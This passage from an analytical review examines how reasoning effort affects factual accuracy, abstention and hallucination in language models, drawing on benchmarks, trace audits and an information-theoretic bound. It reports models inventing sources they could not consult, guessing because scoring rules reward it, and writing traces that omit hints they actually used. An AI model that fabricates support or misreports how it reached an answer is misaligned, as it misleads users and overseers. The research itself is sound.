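| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3 | 30.0 | 66.7 | 90.1 |

With reasoning, GPT-5 doubled its accuracy and made fewer errors, using an average of only 477 reasoning tokens. This fits the large gains in recall from turning reasoning on and suggests that most of the benefit comes early in the reasoning. Qwen3-8B was no more accurate with reasoning, but it abstained far more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted many more questions, at about the same error rate. The Claude comparison is harder to interpret because the prompt for the reasoning runs also told the model to use up its thinking tokens.

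The GPT-5 mini rows cover the same step as the LLMpedia ablation, from minimal to low effort. On SimpleQA's short questions, that step halved the model's wrong answers and made it decline more than a third of the questions. In LLMpedia's encyclopedia articles, the share of its claims supported by Wikipedia fell after the same step. A growing willingness to guess is a poor explanation for that drop, since on SimpleQA it appeared only above low effort. GPT-5 mini may have become more cautious at low effort but had little chance to act on it in the articles. A model can abstain there by leaving out a detail, but LLMpedia's quota of links discouraged that.

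### Results for newer models by effort level

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs a similar test, *AA-Omniscience*, on many more models. The test originally had 6,000 questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate", which differs from the hallucination ratio, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that aren't correct, including abstentions. Multiplying that rate by one minus the accuracy gives the share of all questions answered wrongly.

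The table does this for results from early 2026, in percentages. The second-to-last column includes partial answers, which the firm counts as neither correct nor wrong.

| Model | Effort | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Published hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Minimal | 18.2 | 72.3 | 9.5 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | Medium | 22.2 | 33.0 | 44.8 | 42.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | High | 24.0 | 41.1 | 34.9 | 54.1 |
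| GPT-5 | Minimal | 28.1 | 62.0 | 9.9 | 86.2 |
| GPT-5 | Low | 37.4 | 47.5 | 15.1 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5 | High | 40.7 | 48.7 | 10.6 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 29.3 | 43.0 | 27.7 | 60.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 37.7 | 37.7 | 24.6 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | Xhigh | 43.8 | 44.8 | 11.4 | 79.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Low | 14.2 | 74.3 | 11.5 | 86.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | High | 15.5 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 94.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Low | 47.1 | 44.9 | 8.0 | 84.9 |
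| Gemini 3 Pro | High | 55.9 | 40.1 | 4.0 | 90.9 |

Once these models were reasoning at all, every one of them abstained less at its highest effort. The same thing happened in the 14-model study, which used different questions and prompts, so it is probably a real tendency of models from this period. In that study, GPT-5 mini also gave far fewer wrong answers after the first step up from minimal effort, then more again at high effort.

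The value of the extra attempts depends on how many of them are right. Between medium and high effort, GPT-5 mini gained about two points in correct answers and eight in wrong ones, while GPT-5.2 gained about six points in correct answers and seven in wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro gained nearly nine points in correct answers and gave fewer wrong ones. Its published hallucination rate still rose from 84.9% to 90.9%, which on its own would suggest that high effort had made the model less reliable. The rate rose because its denominator excludes correct answers, and so shrank proportionally more than the number of wrong answers did.

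Claude models may behave differently. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more questions correctly (45.7%, up from 40.7%), gave fewer wrong answers (32.5%, down from 44.7%), and declined more often. This compares reasoning on with reasoning off, so it doesn't show what a larger budget would do.

The results for more recent models are reassuring but limited. The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5 a net score of 35 at xhigh effort and 37 at max, with accuracy of 60% and 61%, so the model answered about a quarter of the questions wrong at either setting. Artificial Analysis later scored GPT-6 Astra at 44 on high and 43 on xhigh. Both pairs are neighbouring settings near the top of the scale, so they provide little evidence about the effect of moving from low to high.

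### How much the prompt matters

Zhao and colleagues told most of the models in their 14-model study to answer only when they were sure, and otherwise to say "I don't know". With this instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions, so Zhao and colleagues removed it for those two models. GPT-5 mini's increase in guessing of more than 15 points therefore occurred without an instruction to abstain when unsure.

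The researchers also removed the instruction for four other models on SimpleQA. Without it, Qwen3-8B's hallucination ratio exceeded 90%, compared with 30.0% when it had the instruction and reasoned to its natural length. The ratios for o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both exceeded 70%. Longer reasoning still did not consistently improve accuracy or reduce hallucinations.

A sentence or two in the prompt changed Qwen3-8B's result by about 60 points, while switching its reasoning on changed it by 47 points. The largest change on SimpleQA from lengthening a model's reasoning was 25 points, for gpt-oss-20b. A user who wants fewer false statements should probably change the prompt before the effort level. However, a cautious model also withholds some correct answers. With the instruction, GPT-5 mini declined more than 80% of the questions, so it answered fewer than 20% correctly, compared with 22.1%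 at low effort without the instruction.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Every question in SimpleQA has an answer, so a better-informed model should abstain less on it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and Chaudhuri, 2025) instead tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions with unknown answers, missing details or false premises. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average. Abstention got worse even in mathematics and science, where developers train reasoning models most directly, and making models larger hardly helped.

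The 24% is an effect of training, so it doesn't show that a given model abstains less when it has a larger budget. But it makes it more plausible that the tendency to answer comes from how developers train reasoning models. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that such models often internally represent whether a problem is solvable but still fail to abstain. If so, part of the failure lies in turning that representation into an explicit "I don't know", which a larger budget wouldn't necessarily fix.

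### Do scoring rules teach models to guess?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate because of how developers train and test them. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only raise a model's score. They compare models to students guessing on a hard exam. They want the leading benchmarks to change their scoring, since adding separate hallucination tests would leave the incentive to guess in place.

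How strong the incentive is depends on the rule. Let p be the chance that a guess is right. Under the net score, a guess is worth p − (1 − p) on average, so it pays only when p is above 50%. Zhao and colleagues also report an F-score, which can be written as

F = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

A guess with probability p of being right adds 2p on average to the numerator of the F-score and 1 to the denominator, so guessing tends to raise the score, F, whenever p is greater than F/2. GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA was about 52%, so a guess with a 27% chance of being right would have improved it on average. This helps explain why GPT-5's F-score stayed level while its hallucination ratio rose by nine points.

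Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a stricter rule. The firm's overall index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. If a is the accuracy and h the hallucination rate, and there are no partial answers, a guess pays when

p > 1 / (2(1 − a) + 1 − h)

For a model with 60% accuracy and a 50% hallucination rate, the threshold is 77%. That is close to what Kalai and colleagues ask for, but it applies to only 15% of the index.

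Tests that use a model as the judge can also favour guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), WildBench scores chat responses on a ten-point scale with some room for partial credit, but its guidelines suggest a lower score for "I don't know" than for a fair answer with minor hallucinations.

The incentive argument explains why models guess, but not why they guess more after longer reasoning. A model doesn't normally know how a test is scored when it answers, so the scoring rule has to influence it earlier, through training rewards and developers' choices. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to keep looking until it has something to submit, by rewarding only correct final answers, and a larger budget gives it more time to find a candidate. None of these studies tested this explanation. If it is right, a model trained with a penalty for wrong answers should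 not abstain less as its budget grows.

Recent models show that heavy reasoning and frequent abstention can go together. At max effort, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 revision with the easiest questions removed, Gemini 4 Argon's rate was only 4% at high effort. A low rate doesn't prove that a model knows much, since the small model MiniCPM5-1B reached 1% on the older version, presumably by declining nearly everything it couldn't answer. But GPT-6 Astra was also four points more accurate than its predecessor, so it guessed less without losing accuracy.

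## How do invented details in the reasoning reach the answer?

A model that reasons for longer writes more statements before it answers, and some of them are false. True statements can make the answer easier to recall. False ones may lead the model to a wrong answer, or they may only be a sign that it couldn't have recalled the right one anyway. Most of the evidence comes from short questions, where researchers can compare one answer with one reasoning trace.

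### An audit of 100 traces per question

Gekhman and colleagues checked the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote while reasoning about questions from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions, using 100 traces per question. As in the priming experiment, they extracted the factual statements from each trace and removed those that repeated or answered the question. If they had kept the answers, any trace that stated a wrong answer would have counted as containing a false fact. Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with web search, then checked each remaining statement separately.

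The researchers dropped traces that contained no facts or whose facts the judge couldn't label correct or incorrect. They called a trace "clean" if every fact in it was correct and "hallucinated" if at least one was incorrect.

| Questions | Correct answers, clean traces | Correct answers, traces with a false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

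A false fact in the reasoning made a wrong answer more likely but far from certain. On SimpleQA-Verified, 58.6% of the reasoning traces without a false fact also ended in a wrong answer.

The judge's instructions probably inflated the count of false facts. The judge had to label a statement incorrect if it found no evidence for it, much as LLMpedia's judge seems to have done in the ablation, so a true but obscure fact could count as an invention. The researchers checked ten "correct" and ten "incorrect" labels by hand and agreed with all of them, but with only ten checks of each kind, the error rate for either label could still be as high as about 26%.

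### Clean and hallucinated traces for the same question

Hard questions could produce the whole gap, because a model that knows little about a subject will tend to get both the supporting facts and the answer wrong. In this invented example, false facts have no effect at all:

| | Clean traces | Correct | Traces with a false fact | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
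| Hard question | 10 | 1 (10%) | 90 | 9 (10%) |
| Both together | 100 | 73 (73%) | 100 | 17 (17%) |

To control for difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues compared hallucinated and clean traces for the same question, using only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted the share of correct answers from hallucinated traces against the share from clean ones. If false facts made no difference, the points would scatter around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slopes were 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions.

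If a slope of 0.84 is read as a ratio, a question with 50% correct answers from clean traces would have 42% from hallucinated ones. Applying the two slopes to the averages in the first table would give gaps of about 7 and 10 points, compared with pooled gaps of 15 and 39. These estimates are rough because the within-question comparison covers fewer questions, but question difficulty probably explains most of the gap on EntityQuestions.

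Even the smaller gap may be too large. The researchers left out questions that the model always got right, or always got wrong, with both kinds of trace. Those points lie exactly on the no-effect line, so removing them can lower the slope. Random variation can lower it too, because noise in the horizontal values flattens an ordinary regression line, and a share based on ten traces can easily be 15 points off. If the model's true accuracy averaged 50% across questions, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the expected slope with no effect would be about 0.92 with 20 clean traces per question and 0.85 with ten. Many questions probably had more traces than that. The average difference within questions would have avoided the problem, but the researchers report only the slopes.

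### Why the audit doesn't prove causation

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports on errors in reasoning. The facts in the audit "were observed rather than inserted", so confidence or some other property of the traces may explain the gap.

The number of facts in a trace is one such property. If each fact has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that a trace contains a false one is 10% with two facts and 54% with 15. A model may well list more facts when it can't find the answer. Those traces would then be both "hallucinated" more often and wrong more often, even if no false fact influenced an answer.

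An early mistake could also cause both the error in the reasoning and the error in the answer. If a model confuses two composers with the same name, it may write a false birthplace in its trace and a false date in its answer, even though the birthplace didn't influence the date. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) gives an artificial example. The researchers asked a small distilled model, R1-Qwen-7B, for a haiku about a quark, and implanted the concept "antibiotic" in the model. The implanted concept led the model to claim falsely in its reasoning that the user had changed the topic to antibiotics, and then to write a haiku about antibiotics.

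False facts in a trace don't always come from missing knowledge. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) reports that models often state a fact wrongly in the middle of a trace but get it right when asked about it separately. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) also reports cases in which a model answers correctly without reasoning but wrongly after writing a trace. A single such case could be luck, since a model's answers vary between attempts.

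### What happens when researchers change the trace?

Researchers have to insert a false detail into a reasoning trace to find out whether it causes a wrong answer. Experiments that did this in other kinds of task gave conflicting results.

Text inserted into a reasoning trace can change the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models for 50 kinds of list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each kind, they chose an item that the models nearly always included, such as Einstein, and began the trace with a reason to leave it out. Without the inserted text, the models included the chosen items in more than 99% of their lists. With it, the Qwen models included them in 7% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 26% or 44%, depending on the reason. But these lists are matters of opinion,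 and the inserted text was in effect an instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that a false supporting fact would change answers as much.

In mathematics, science and logic, models mostly recover from false statements inserted into their reasoning. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested this on nine open-weight models in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. They cut a correct reasoning trace at some point, added an invented mathematical fact or another disruption, and let the model continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, and often responded to the insertion with a phrase such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right". When the researchers instead rewrote the trace in a more assertive style without changing its content, the models expressed less doubt and made more mistakes.

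In eight of the nine models, the rest of the trace was 11% to 66% longer after an invented fact. A false statement can therefore make a trace longer, so a correlation between long traces and false facts doesn't show that length caused the errors.

Models may not recover this way when they recall facts. The researchers used only problems that all the models had already solved, and a model can find a false step in a calculation by reworking it. It can't derive the year of an award from anything else it has written, so it may leave a false year uncorrected.

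Correcting an error in the trace doesn't reliably fix the answer. In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied questions about internet technical standards. They edited traces that had led to hallucinated answers, and reversed the outcome in only 22.5% of cases. Perhaps the models produced the same error again from the same faulty memory, which would mean the corrected sentence was more a symptom than a cause.

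Researchers could run the missing experiment fairly simply by taking clean traces from recall questions, replacing one true fact with a false one of similar length, and having the model answer again. Gekhman and colleagues already had most of the tools, since they replaced whole traces with filler and with lists of facts. Yu and colleagues propose a broader version, in which researchers would insert supported, unsupported and refuted statements and measure how often the model reuses each kind.

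### From "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure"

Zhao and colleagues give an example of how a guess can become a confident answer. They asked gpt-oss-20b what year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of AAAI, an artificial intelligence society. At low effort, the model generated several possible years between 2009 and 2014, expressed uncertainty and answered "I don't know".

At high effort, the model tried 2008 and 2004 before suggesting "maybe in 2005". It then recalled reading about the award, imagined an entry on Mylopoulos' CV and cited a list on the AAAI website, though it had no access to any of these sources. After mentioning 2005 more than 20 times, it wrote "I'm fairly sure it's 2005" and gave that as its answer, but the reference answer is 1993.

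The model had also written that the fellowships began in 2001. If the reference answer of 1993 is right, this was false and ruled out the correct year. The model then considered only dates from 2001 onwards. The false start date may have hurt accuracy as much as the growing confidence did, although the model hadn't considered 1993 at low effort either.

An error early in the reasoning can also spread through valid steps. Another question asked for the villain of a game released ten years before *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* by the same developer. At both effort levels, gpt-oss-20b dated *Wonderlands* to 2024 instead of 2022, so it looked for a game from 2014 instead of 2012. At low effort, it gave up. At high effort, it invented a plot for the 2014 game, attributed a summary of it to Wikipedia, and settled on an alien ship as the villain.

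Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved similarly on the question about a bail bond. The summary of its reasoning describes CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents as agreeing on $2 million, though the model couldn't search.

Zhao and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for what one already believes. The examples fit that description well, but the researchers didn't measure how often models invent support for a guess or test whether the invented support changed the answers.

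### Did the wrong answer appear earlier?

Zhao and colleagues measured where gpt-oss-20b's wrong final answers first appeared in its reasoning traces and concluded that they appear earlier with more reasoning. On SimpleQA, the average position was 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, it moved from 68.2% to 26.3%.

But these positions are percentages of the trace, and the SimpleQA traces had become more than eight times as long. If a low-effort trace has 100 tokens and a high-effort trace has 800, the averages work out roughly as follows:

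| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the trace | 100 tokens | 800 tokens |
| First mention of the wrong answer | token 46 | token 138 |
| Tokens after the first mention | 54 | 662 |

The wrong answer first appeared about three times as many tokens into the trace. If it had stayed at token 46, its relative position would have fallen to 5.7%, so the increase in trace length more than explains the drop in relative position. If the traces grew to more than about 2.7 times their original length, the wrong answer first appeared at a later token. This calculation assumes that the traces with wrong answers grew about as much as the rest.

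The questions behind the two averages also differ, because most of the new wrong answers at high effort came from questions the model had declined at low effort. The figures do show that the model wrote much more after first mentioning the answer it would give. It could have used that text to invent support, check alternatives or repeat itself. Zhao and colleagues also found that the wrong answers recurred more often in longer traces, but a longer trace has more room for repetition. The same measurements for correct answers would show whether early mention and repetition are specific to wrong answers.

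### Loops and mismatches

Repetition can also prevent a model from answering. Yao and colleagues use the term "flaw repetition" for traces in which a model keeps rewording the same faulty idea. For instance, when DeepMath-Zero was asked to recall a line from the television series *House of the Dragon*, it wrote slight variations of one invented quotation until it reached its length limit, and never gave an answer.

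They also looked for "think-answer mismatch", where the answer doesn't agree with the reasoning before it. A distilled DeepSeek model reasoned its way, without much confidence, to Freddie Keppard as the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band. It then answered Fred Hager. (The reference answer is Keppard, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

Qwen3-32B judged how often the two patterns occurred among wrong answers, as percentages:

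| Model | Repetition, SimpleQA | Repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 5.6 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepMath-Zero | 17.8 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| DPSK-Qwen-7B | 9.7 | 17.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

GLM-4-Z1-32B, which was trained with both fine-tuning on worked examples and reinforcement learning, had the lowest rates. But even in DeepMath-Zero, more than three quarters of the wrong answers showed neither pattern. Mismatches between the trace and the answer were rare in all three models, so checking only whether the two agree would miss nearly all of the wrong answers.

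### Does expressed certainty predict what is true?

If a model's trace contains hedging, the model could in principle leave the doubtful details out of its answer. Lu and colleagues found that when the model answered wrongly about material it had probably seen in training, its traces contained an average of 37 hedging words such as "perhaps", compared with 17 when it answered correctly. The traces for wrong answers were also longer, but they still had about 60% more hedging per token. The wrong answers themselves were about a third as long as the correct ones, and the researchers describe them as overly confident.

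The study closest to encyclopedia articles is *Can You Trust What I Think?* (Xu 2026, AAAI proceedings). Xu had reasoning models write biographies, split both the reasoning traces and the biographies into single facts, and removed passages that were only planning. Xu then labeled each piece of reasoning by how certain it sounded and matched the facts in the biography to the reasoning behind them. Statements in the reasoning that sounded certain were more likely to appear in the biography and more likely to be correct. Xu calls these results preliminary and says they need testing on more models and datasets.

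If the finding holds up, reasoning partly works as a filter, because a model can consider a doubtful detail and then drop it. That would be evidence against the idea that longer reasoning only adds speculation to the answer. But the filter works only if the details a model is certain about are more likely to be correct. In the Mylopoulos example, gpt-oss-20b grew more certain as it reasoned, without any new information. Running Xu's analysis at several effort levels would show whether confident statements become less reliable as traces grow.

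### Do traces show how a model reached its answer?

All of this assumes that the text of a trace is related to how the model reaches its answer. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. Among cases where the model used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Traces that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average, so a model can write a long justification for an answer it reached another way. The invented support for 2005 might be a justification of this kind.

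The experiment is limited because it used two older models and, as Anthropic acknowledges, questions that weren't hard enough to require a trace. A model that must recall a chain of facts may depend more on what it has written. Hao and colleagues' lists also show that a trace can influence the answer, but the models in that study rarely gave the inserted reason when asked why they had omitted an item. When the inserted reason was one of the most extreme, they gave it in only 1% to 18% of cases.

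The objection is most serious for studies that explain errors by reading traces, such as those by Zhao and Yao and their colleagues. It matters less for the audit, because a false fact in a trace can be a useful warning even if it didn't cause the wrong answer. Another reason for caution is that meaningless filler can improve accuracy, which shows that a trace can help a model for reasons unrelated to its content.

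Outsiders can't begin such an analysis for LLMpedia because OpenAI hides GPT-5 mini's raw traces. With the full traces, a researcher could look for details that appear in both the reasoning and the article. But as Yu and colleagues caution, repetition alone doesn't show that a later claim depends on an earlier one. GPT-5 mini might have drawn the same wrong detail from memory twice.

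## Can thinking supply a fact the model never learned?

A model that works from memory builds its reasoning trace from its parameters and the prompt. If neither contains a fact, the model can only guess, and a longer trace shouldn't make the guess better. Zhao and colleagues formalized this intuition as a theorem and offer it to explain the mostly flat accuracy of their 14 models. The theorem holds, but it is less informative than it looks, because nobody knows how much information about each answer the models had stored.

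### Arbitrary facts

The theorem is about arbitrary facts, a concept that Zhao and colleagues took from Kalai and colleagues. A fact is arbitrary if the question it answers has m possible answers, the true answer, A, is equally likely to be any of them, and the answers to other questions give no clue to it. An obscure engineer's birthday is close to arbitrary. Nobody can work it out from her nationality or other people's birthdays, so a model must have learned it in training. Her birthplace is less arbitrary, since a Swedish engineer was probably born in Sweden.

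Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, written H. With m equally likely answers, H(A) = log m. In base 2 the unit is the bit, so a birthday has log₂ 365 = 8.5 bits of entropy (ignoring leap years), about as much uncertainty as eight or nine coin tosses. The mutual information between A and something else, B, is the amount by which knowing B reduces that uncertainty:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

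The mutual information is 8.5 bits if B is the engineer's birth certificate and zero if B is the result of an unrelated coin toss.

B can also be a trained model, written p̂. If the training documents gave the engineer's birthday, they would have been different had she been born on another day. The model trained on them could then have come out slightly different, so it would carry information about the date. If no document gave any hint of the date, the model would be the same whatever the date was, and I(A; p̂) would be zero.

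### The chain from truth to output

Zhao and colleagues describe closed-book reasoning as a chain:

A → p̂ → T → R

The true answer affects the trained model through the training data. The model generates the transcript T, which includes every reasoning token, and the final output R depends on the transcript. The true answer has no other route into the transcript, because each new token depends only on the prompt, the earlier text, the model and chance. It follows that

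I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; p̂)

This is the data-processing inequality. To prove it, we can add up the information that the model and the transcript together give about A in two orders. Counting the model first, the total is I(A; p̂), because the transcript adds nothing further. Counting the transcript first, the total is I(A; T) plus whatever the model adds, which can't be negative. The two totals are equal, so I(A; T) can't be larger than I(A; p̂). The same argument works for the step from transcript to output.

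The theorem also covers methods other than a single long trace, such as sampling many answers and choosing the most common one, or reading the probabilities the model assigns to each candidate answer.

Fano's inequality converts the limit on information into a limit on accuracy:

error rate ≥ 1 − (I(A; p̂) + log 2) / log m

Abstentions count as errors here. Suppose someone sees the model's output and wants to know the true answer. They could first ask whether the output is right, a yes-or-no question that resolves at most one bit, or log 2, of uncertainty. After that, no uncertainty remains if the output is right, and at most log m remains if it is wrong. The uncertainty left after seeing the output is therefore at most log 2 + error rate × log m. It is also at least log m − I(A; p̂), because the output can't provide more information about the answer than the model contains. Combining these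 two inequalities gives the bound.

### A birthday with 365 possible dates

For a model with no information about the birthday, the lower bound on the error rate is 1 − 1/8.51, or about 88%. Blind guessing is wrong 99.7% of the time (364 out of 365), and no method can do better, since the output has no connection with the date. The bound is valid but loose, because it allows about 43 times as many correct answers as are possible.

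The bound is loose mainly because it allows a full bit for whether the output is right. When a guess is almost certainly wrong, learning that it was wrong provides far less than a bit of information. Using the correct value raises the bound to 99.3%.

The same formula shows what changes when the model has some information:

| What the model has learned | Information | Lowest error rate allowed by the bound | Lowest error rate possible |
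|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 88.3% | 99.7% |
| The month of birth | 3.6 bits | 46.1% | 96.7% |
| The full date, with a probability of one half | 4.3 bits | 38.3% | 49.9% |
| The full date | 8.5 bits | 0% | 0% |

Knowing the month provides over 40% of the information but hardly any correct answers, so a low bound on the error rate doesn't mean that a model could do well. The bound falls to zero once the model lacks no more than one bit of the information. For yes-or-no questions it is always zero, so the theorem doesn't limit accuracy on them.

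If some answers are likelier than others, the bound becomes

error rate ≥ (H(A) − I(A; p̂) − log 2) / log m

When one answer is much more common than the others, a model can often be right by guessing it. Many details in an encyclopedia article, such as an engineer's birthplace, can be guessed this way. A model can add them without having learned anything about the subject, and some will be true.

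### What the theorem leaves open

The ceiling on accuracy is the same for every reasoning budget, so the ceiling can explain why accuracy stays flat only if the models were already close to it. Zhao and colleagues call a question information-limited if the model contains too little information about the answer, and compute-limited if it has the information but hasn't fully used it. More reasoning can help only with compute-limited questions.

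When reasoning failed to raise the accuracy of two Qwen3 models on SimpleQA, the researchers suggested that the models may have lacked the information. That is plausible for such small models, but the researchers inferred it from the result it is meant to explain and had no separate way to check it. A test like WikiProfile could show whether the models had encoded the facts. The strongest models tested on WikiProfile had encoded nearly all of them, which leaves reasoning plenty of room to improve accuracy on facts like those. In the experiment by Mobini and colleagues, the extra verifiable references that GPT-5.5 gave at high effort must also have come from information already in the model or the prompt.

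Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted message contains everything its sender wrote, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) uses this example to introduce a measure that depends on the reader's computing power. Computation can create usable information by that measure. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't conflict with the data-processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. A model that has encoded a fact but can't recall it directly is much like the reader who can't decrypt the message.

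Reasoning can also derive answers that were not in the model's training data. Zhao and colleagues write such an answer as A = f(c, K), where c is the question, K is background knowledge and f is the reasoning that combines them. For example, if no training text states which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, a model can work it out from the year of his death and the album's release date.

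Nor does the theorem predict whether hallucinations will rise. For arbitrary facts, it implies only that

hallucination ratio ≥ answer rate − (I(A; p̂) + log 2) / log m

With no information about the birthdays, the last term is 11.7%. A model that answers 60% of such questions must give wrong answers to at least 48.3% of all the questions. If it answers 10%, the bound is negative and rules out nothing, and a model that always abstains never hallucinates. The answer rate has to be measured in experiments. Zhao and colleagues also had five models answer each question up to 15 times and submit the most common answer. The theorem covers this method too, but here the hallucination ratio fell for all five models, mostly because they abstained more.

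The inequality also allows a model to lose information as it reasons. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, reasoning overturned some of the Qwen3 models' correct answers, though it also recovered some answers they had missed.

### GPT-5 mini with and without search

A search tool gives the model a second source of information. If O is the set of documents the tool can reach, the upper limit on the information the model can have about A rises from I(A; p̂) to I(A; (p̂, O)), and a model that reasons for longer may use more of what O contains.

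Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark by Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025). Each question combines several obscure clues. One asks for the title of a 1980s animated film discussed in a 2023 article, and identifies the article's author only as someone who shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal. The full benchmark has 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking that the collection contains the evidence for every answer. The collection also includes many pages that look relevant but don't help.

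With search, more reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut its hallucination ratio from 16.6% to 8.0%. The model didn't improve by declining more questions, since the share it declined fell slightly, from 42.2% to 39.0%. Among the questions it attempted, the error rate fell from about 29% to 13%. Without search, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy didn't change and its hallucination ratio rose by more than ten percentage points.

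With 200 questions, the margin of error on the accuracy gain is up to ten points, but the contrast is still convincing because both conditions used the same model and questions. Almost nobody could answer BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory, though, so the result without search is probably weak evidence about a biography of a well-known person.

### More thinking or more searching?

A model at higher effort also tends to search more, so the gain may come from finding more documents and not from thinking harder about them. Chen, Ma and colleagues recorded both for two open-weight models, using a search tool that matches documents by meaning:

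| Model | Effort | Correct | Evidence documents found | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low | 13.4% | 17.4% | 1.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 29.9% | 41.3% | 13.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | High | 34.6% | 49.3% | 23.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Low | 24.9% | 22.5% | 2.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medium | 37.6% | 43.5% | 9.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | High | 42.9% | 52.6% | 18.4 |

For both models, the share of evidence found grew by a larger factor than accuracy, so finding more documents could explain the whole gain. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) repeated the test with gpt-oss-20b and got a similar result. Accuracy rose from 15.2% at low effort to 36.0% at high effort, while searches rose from about two to more than 26 per question.

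Another test by Chen, Ma and colleagues supports this explanation. GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning trace, had more trouble finding the evidence than reading it. It answered 93.5% of questions correctly when given all the evidence documents for each one. When it had to search for the documents itself, it answered 35.4% correctly with the same search tool and 14.6% with a simpler keyword search tool.

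Allowing more searches doesn't reliably help, though. In *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026), the accuracy of an ordinary search agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash stayed between 31% and 39% on BrowseComp-Plus as its limit rose from 10 to 50 decisions. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean benchmark, doubled the limit from 10 searches to 20, and accuracy fell by one point for one model and rose by four for another. A model that searches better may also need fewer attempts. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy with about 19 tool calls per question, while an earlier system using GPT-5.2 made 74 and did no better. Higher effort may therefore help by producing better searches as well as more of them.

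On easier questions, reasoning effort hardly matters even with search. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave o4-mini a Wikipedia search tool and 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Raising effort from low to high changed accuracy on the answerable half from 74.1% to 74.6%, and correct abstention on the other half from 46.6% to 45.4%. With about 594 questions in each half, both changes are well within the margin of error, though Xie and colleagues treat them as real trends. The computation used per correct response nearly tripled. By their formula for computation, o4-mini made fewer than two searches per question even at high effort, so it had little extra evidence to reason about.

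Search can make models worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions, because it nearly always returns something. One such question asks for the capital of Georgia without specifying the country or the US state. On average across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered correct abstention from 53.6% to 47.7%. More than half of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B. Across the other eight models, correct abstention fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%.

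### Do long reports become more accurate?

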